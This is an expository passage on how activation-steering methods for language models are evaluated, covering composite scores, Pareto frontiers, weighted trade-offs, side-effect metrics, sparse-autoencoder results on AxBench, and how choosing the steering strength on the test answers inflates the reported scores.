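Researchers can also put off choosing a trade-off between attributes and show the whole range. *Steerable by Design* plots the concept score against quality at 12 steering strengths, with quality defined as the harmonic mean of instruction following and fluency. Each method is a curve, and curves further up and to the right are better. On the Pythia model, a difference-of-averages vector came close to the concept score of the paper's own model only at strengths where the vector's quality had collapsed. A table of maximum concept scores would have made the two look similar.

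A curve has to plot the right attributes. To pick the best strength for each method, the same researchers used the harmonic mean of concept and fluency and left out instruction following. R1, R2 and R3 all score 1.33 on that formula, so a complete recipe gets the same score as rambling text that mentions flour in passing. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* reports a better curve than plain difference-of-averages steering for both positive and negative sentiment. But its fluency axis is based on the same probabilities as perplexity, which can reward repetition.

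Separate scores also distinguish opposite failures that a composite would merge. When Macocco and colleagues steered models that had no instruction training, effective methods produced the concept but greatly reduced fluency and instruction following. Models with instruction training stayed fluent and relevant but showed barely more of the concept than without steering. The first problem would need weaker steering, and the second would need stronger steering.

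Some options can be ruled out without any weighting. One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. R1 dominates R0, because it scores higher for the bridge and the same on every other attribute, and R2 dominates both R3 and R4. That leaves R1 and R2, which no other answer dominates. Economists call this set the Pareto frontier. Relabelling the levels cannot change it, which is an advantage over a composite. But the frontier does depend on the scale being fine enough. R0 is ruled out only because R1 loses no points for a stray remark about the colour of the crust, and a reader who finds the remark irritating would want R0 back.

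The frontier becomes less useful with more attributes. If 23 methods had random, unrelated scores on two attributes, about four of them on average would be on the frontier. With 12 attributes, usually all 23 would be, because each method would almost always beat every other on at least one attribute. Real scores are related, so the problem is milder in practice, but a study with a dozen measures still needs a way to combine them.

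### Weights from the intended use

A weighted average is w_C·C + w_I·I + w_F·F, where the weights add up to 1. R2 scores one point higher than R1 on concept and one point lower on fluency, so R2 has the higher average whenever concept has more weight than fluency.

| Use | Weights for C, I, F | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game character obsessed with the bridge | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
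| Cookery assistant with a light theme | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

The game's designers would pick R2 and the cookery company R1. Both choices are reasonable, and an equal-weight composite would not have helped either of them choose. An overall pairwise verdict also depends on weights, but nobody can see or change them. Explicit weights can be seen and changed, but people rarely know what theirs are. Most people would find it easier to choose between R1 and R2 than to say whether fluency deserves 0.2 or 0.3, so asking them to make a few choices between real answers may be the best way to find their weights.

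Weights also can't represent a preference for a moderate amount of a concept. In all the composites above, more of the concept is always better, but the cookery company may want only one or two mentions of the bridge. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, instead measure the distance from a target. They studied models that rewrote texts on request, not models with steered activations, but the same measure works for both. Each text is a point whose coordinates are attributes such as reading difficulty and formality, each scaled from 0 to 1. The error is the straight-line distance between the text the user wanted and the text the model wrote.

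They split this error into two parts. Suppose a user wants reading difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises difficulty by 0.3 and formality by 0.4.

- The total error is √(0.1² + 0.4²), or 0.41.
- Miscalibration, the error in the requested direction divided by the size of the request, is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25.
- The side effect, the unrequested movement divided by all the movement, is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

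The model got the difficulty nearly right but produced a text the user didn't ask for. Side effects like this were typical. The median side effect was 0.718 even for Llama-3.3-70B, the best of the Llama models on this measure. Larger models came closer than smaller ones to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were almost as large.

### Eleven side effects in one number

The problem of too many attributes is acute in SteerScope, Yang and colleagues' comparison of 23 methods on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how strongly the target concept appears, 11 measure side effects, and three measure how well a method transfers to other languages and how much it depends on its training examples.

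For each side effect, they subtract the steered model's score from the unsteered model's and divide by the length of the scale, reversing the sign for metrics where a low score is good. The composite is the plain average of the 11 results. A value of 0.12 means the metrics got worse by an average of 12 per cent of their scales.

On both models, any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written instruction also had a larger composite side effect. The most competitive activation method was Heyman and Vandeputte's A-PSR, which learns to reproduce a written instruction's effect on the activations at every layer. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points out of 2, with a composite side effect of 0.12.

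A smaller test comparing languages shows where some of the damage occurs. The table gives changes from the unsteered smaller model on English requests, on scales from 0 to 2. FLAS is the method from *Beyond Steering Vector* that moves activations in several small steps. The last column gives the share of each method's gain in overall score that remained in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained | Instruction lost | Fluency lost | Gain kept in other languages |
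|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

A-PSR gains 0.35 more on concept than the written instruction and loses 0.37 more on instruction following, but Yang and colleagues report that it gets a higher overall score on AxBench. The harmonic mean probably explains this, because an answer that ignores the concept scores 0 overall however good it is. Turning scores of 0, 2 and 2 into 2, 1 and 2 therefore raises the overall score from 0 to 1.5, whereas losing a point of instruction following from an answer with three 2s only lowers it from 2 to 1.5. A method that rarely misses the concept can thus lead on AxBench even if it does more damage to the answers.

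To check whether the result depended on weighting all 11 side effects equally, the researchers recalculated the composite with a million random sets of weights. When every set of weights was equally likely, the written instruction stayed on the frontier in at least 99.8 per cent of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, it stayed there in 89 per cent of draws for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger one. A user who cares about only one or two side effects may therefore find a steering method that beats a written instruction on both counts.

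Being on the frontier only means that no other method had both more of the concept and less damage, and A-PSR may well be on the frontier too. Someone who needs more of the concept than a written instruction produces has a good reason to use A-PSR. The evidence also comes from two fairly small models released in 2024. Newer models follow instructions better, which would probably help written instructions more than it helps steering.

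An average of 11 metrics can hide a large change in one of them. If mathematics got worse by a third of its scale and nothing else changed, the composite would be 0.03. An improvement in one metric can also cancel harm in another. Metrics that use only part of their scale count for less. On questions with two options, for example, guessing gets half the answers right, so accuracy has little room to fall below 0.5. The ranking of the methods also depends on the metric. On both models, the refusal of harmless requests had a weak or negative correlation with most other metrics, so a company worried about needless refusals should use that metric instead of the average.

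*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) squares the changes in score so that rises and falls don't cancel out. It averages the squared changes over all the tests that steering was not meant to affect, then takes the square root. If one score rises by 10 points and another falls by 10, Yang and colleagues' average is 0 and this measure is 10. The measure counts improvements as side effects too. This suits at least one of the tests, which records how often the model agrees with left-leaning statements, because neither direction is an improvement there.

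They then divide the gain on the target by this measure. The resulting ratio is easy to misread because a tiny effect with almost no side effects scores very well. Some of the highest ratios came from steering models away from social bias, where even successful methods improved the target by less than 20 per cent. The ratio is also misleading when steering makes the target worse, because larger side effects then make it look better. If the target gets worse by 5 points, the ratio is −1 when everything else moves by 5 points, but −0.5 when everything else moves by 10. Several of the published ratios are negative, and these are not a sound way to rank failures.

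### Why sparse autoencoders did better in 2026

Sparse autoencoders, the networks that split activations into many separate features, had looked nearly useless for steering on AxBench's composite score. Wu and colleagues reported average overall scores of 0.165 for them, 0.615 for LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute, and 0.894 for a written instruction. In May 2026 Jørgensen and Hansen reported that features from the same family of autoencoders could come close to the LoRA score on the same benchmark. They claim in their subtitle that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, but they report in the text that the features still scored below written instructions.

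They changed several things at once.

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Sampled from a public catalogue | Best matches to topics in online forums |
| Labels | Mostly descriptions by language models | Tags that forum users gave their own posts, such as "baseball" |
| Answers per strength | 10 | 20 |
| Strengths tried | 14 | 20 |

The choice of features seems to matter a great deal. Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their catalogue descriptions and got roughly the low scores that Wu and colleagues had reported. Features chosen by Jørgensen and Hansen's own procedure scored higher, even with the catalogue descriptions. The procedure included a filter for features that seemed likely to affect the model's output, but removing it made only a modest difference.

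The labels also affect the scores. Written instructions, which don't use an autoencoder, also scored higher with the forum tags than with the catalogue descriptions. It is easier to write about baseball than about "References to rental services and associated equipment". This weakens the comparison with LoRA, because Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from the original benchmark, which used its own concepts. LoRA might also have improved with simpler labels, so the claim that autoencoders have caught up with it is unproven until someone trains LoRA on the same tags.

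They did show that the original result reflected the catalogue as much as the autoencoders. Wu and colleagues had conceded in 2025 that shallow descriptions partly explained the poor scores. The new procedure worked on Gemma 2, but the researchers could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with another set of autoencoders.

The overall score doesn't show which attribute causes the remaining gap. The chosen features came close to written instructions on the concept score but fell behind on the overall score, so most of the gap must come from fluency or instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe this kind of steering as controlled damage to the model. A researcher who saw only the overall score might look for better features, when applying the existing ones more gently would help more. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) sets a good example by charting the three separate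 scores beside the overall one, along with how much each varies between training runs.

### Choosing the strength without inflating the score

Most steering methods have a strength setting, and researchers usually report results at the strength that scored best. If they use the same answers to choose the strength and to score it, the reported score will be too high, because they chose that strength partly for a score that was high by chance.

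Suppose that all 14 of AxBench's steering strengths are equally good for some concept, with a true overall score of 1. In Jin and colleagues' data, the overall scores of single answers to one concept had a standard deviation of 0.427, so an average over ten answers has a standard error of 0.135. The highest of 14 such averages will typically be 1.7 standard errors above the true score. A researcher who reports that highest average would report 1.23 instead of 1. This is close to the worst case, because real strengths differ in quality and their averages tend to rise and fall together when they are tested on the same requests. But many published differences between methods are much smaller than 0.23.

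The inflation also favours methods with more settings to try. A written instruction has no strength to adjust, so it gets one draw, while a steering method gets 14 and one with extra settings gets even more.

AxBench's split of the requests into two halves guards against this. The cost is that five answers are a poor basis for choosing among 14 strengths, so the reported score may be lower than a well-chosen strength would have earned. Jørgensen and Hansen get more out of their data with repeated cross-validation:

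1. They divide the 20 answers at each strength into four groups of five.
2. They choose the best strength using three of the groups and score it on the fourth.
3. They do this four times, so that each group serves once as the test.
4. They repeat the whole procedure ten times with different divisions and average the results.

Jørgensen and Hansen write that AxBench used one steering strength for every feature, and they present their own choice of a strength for each feature as an improvement. But Wu and colleagues state that they chose the strength separately for each concept in AxBench. If so, Jørgensen and Hansen's advantage in tuning is smaller than they believed.

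Yang and colleagues used the same requests to choose the strength and to score the outputs, and they acknowledge that this may make the results somewhat optimistic. This matters less in their case because they chose one strength per method for all 500 concepts together. With 5,000 answers at each strength, the calculation above gives an inflation of only 0.01.

Using one fixed strength for every concept removes the problem, as long as nobody chose it by looking at the test results. Jin and colleagues used a single setting throughout and tested it on concepts that were not used in training. They found that performance stayed stable over an eightfold range of settings, so a lucky choice could not have helped them much. For a simpler vector, whose best strength varies widely between concepts, a fixed strength would understate what careful tuning could achieve. It would still be the right test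 for a product in which users type in their own concepts and nobody has time to tune the strength.

The judge's biases affect both the choice of steering strength and its score, even when the requests are held out. We can check the chosen strength with a judge from another developer.

Researchers can also report how much of a result depends on tuning, as *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* does. Its method has two settings besides the steering strength. On AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, the method scored 0.84 with both settings tuned for each concept and 0.70 with both at default values. The best rival steering method scored 0.53, so nearly half of the tuned method's lead comes from tuning these two settings.
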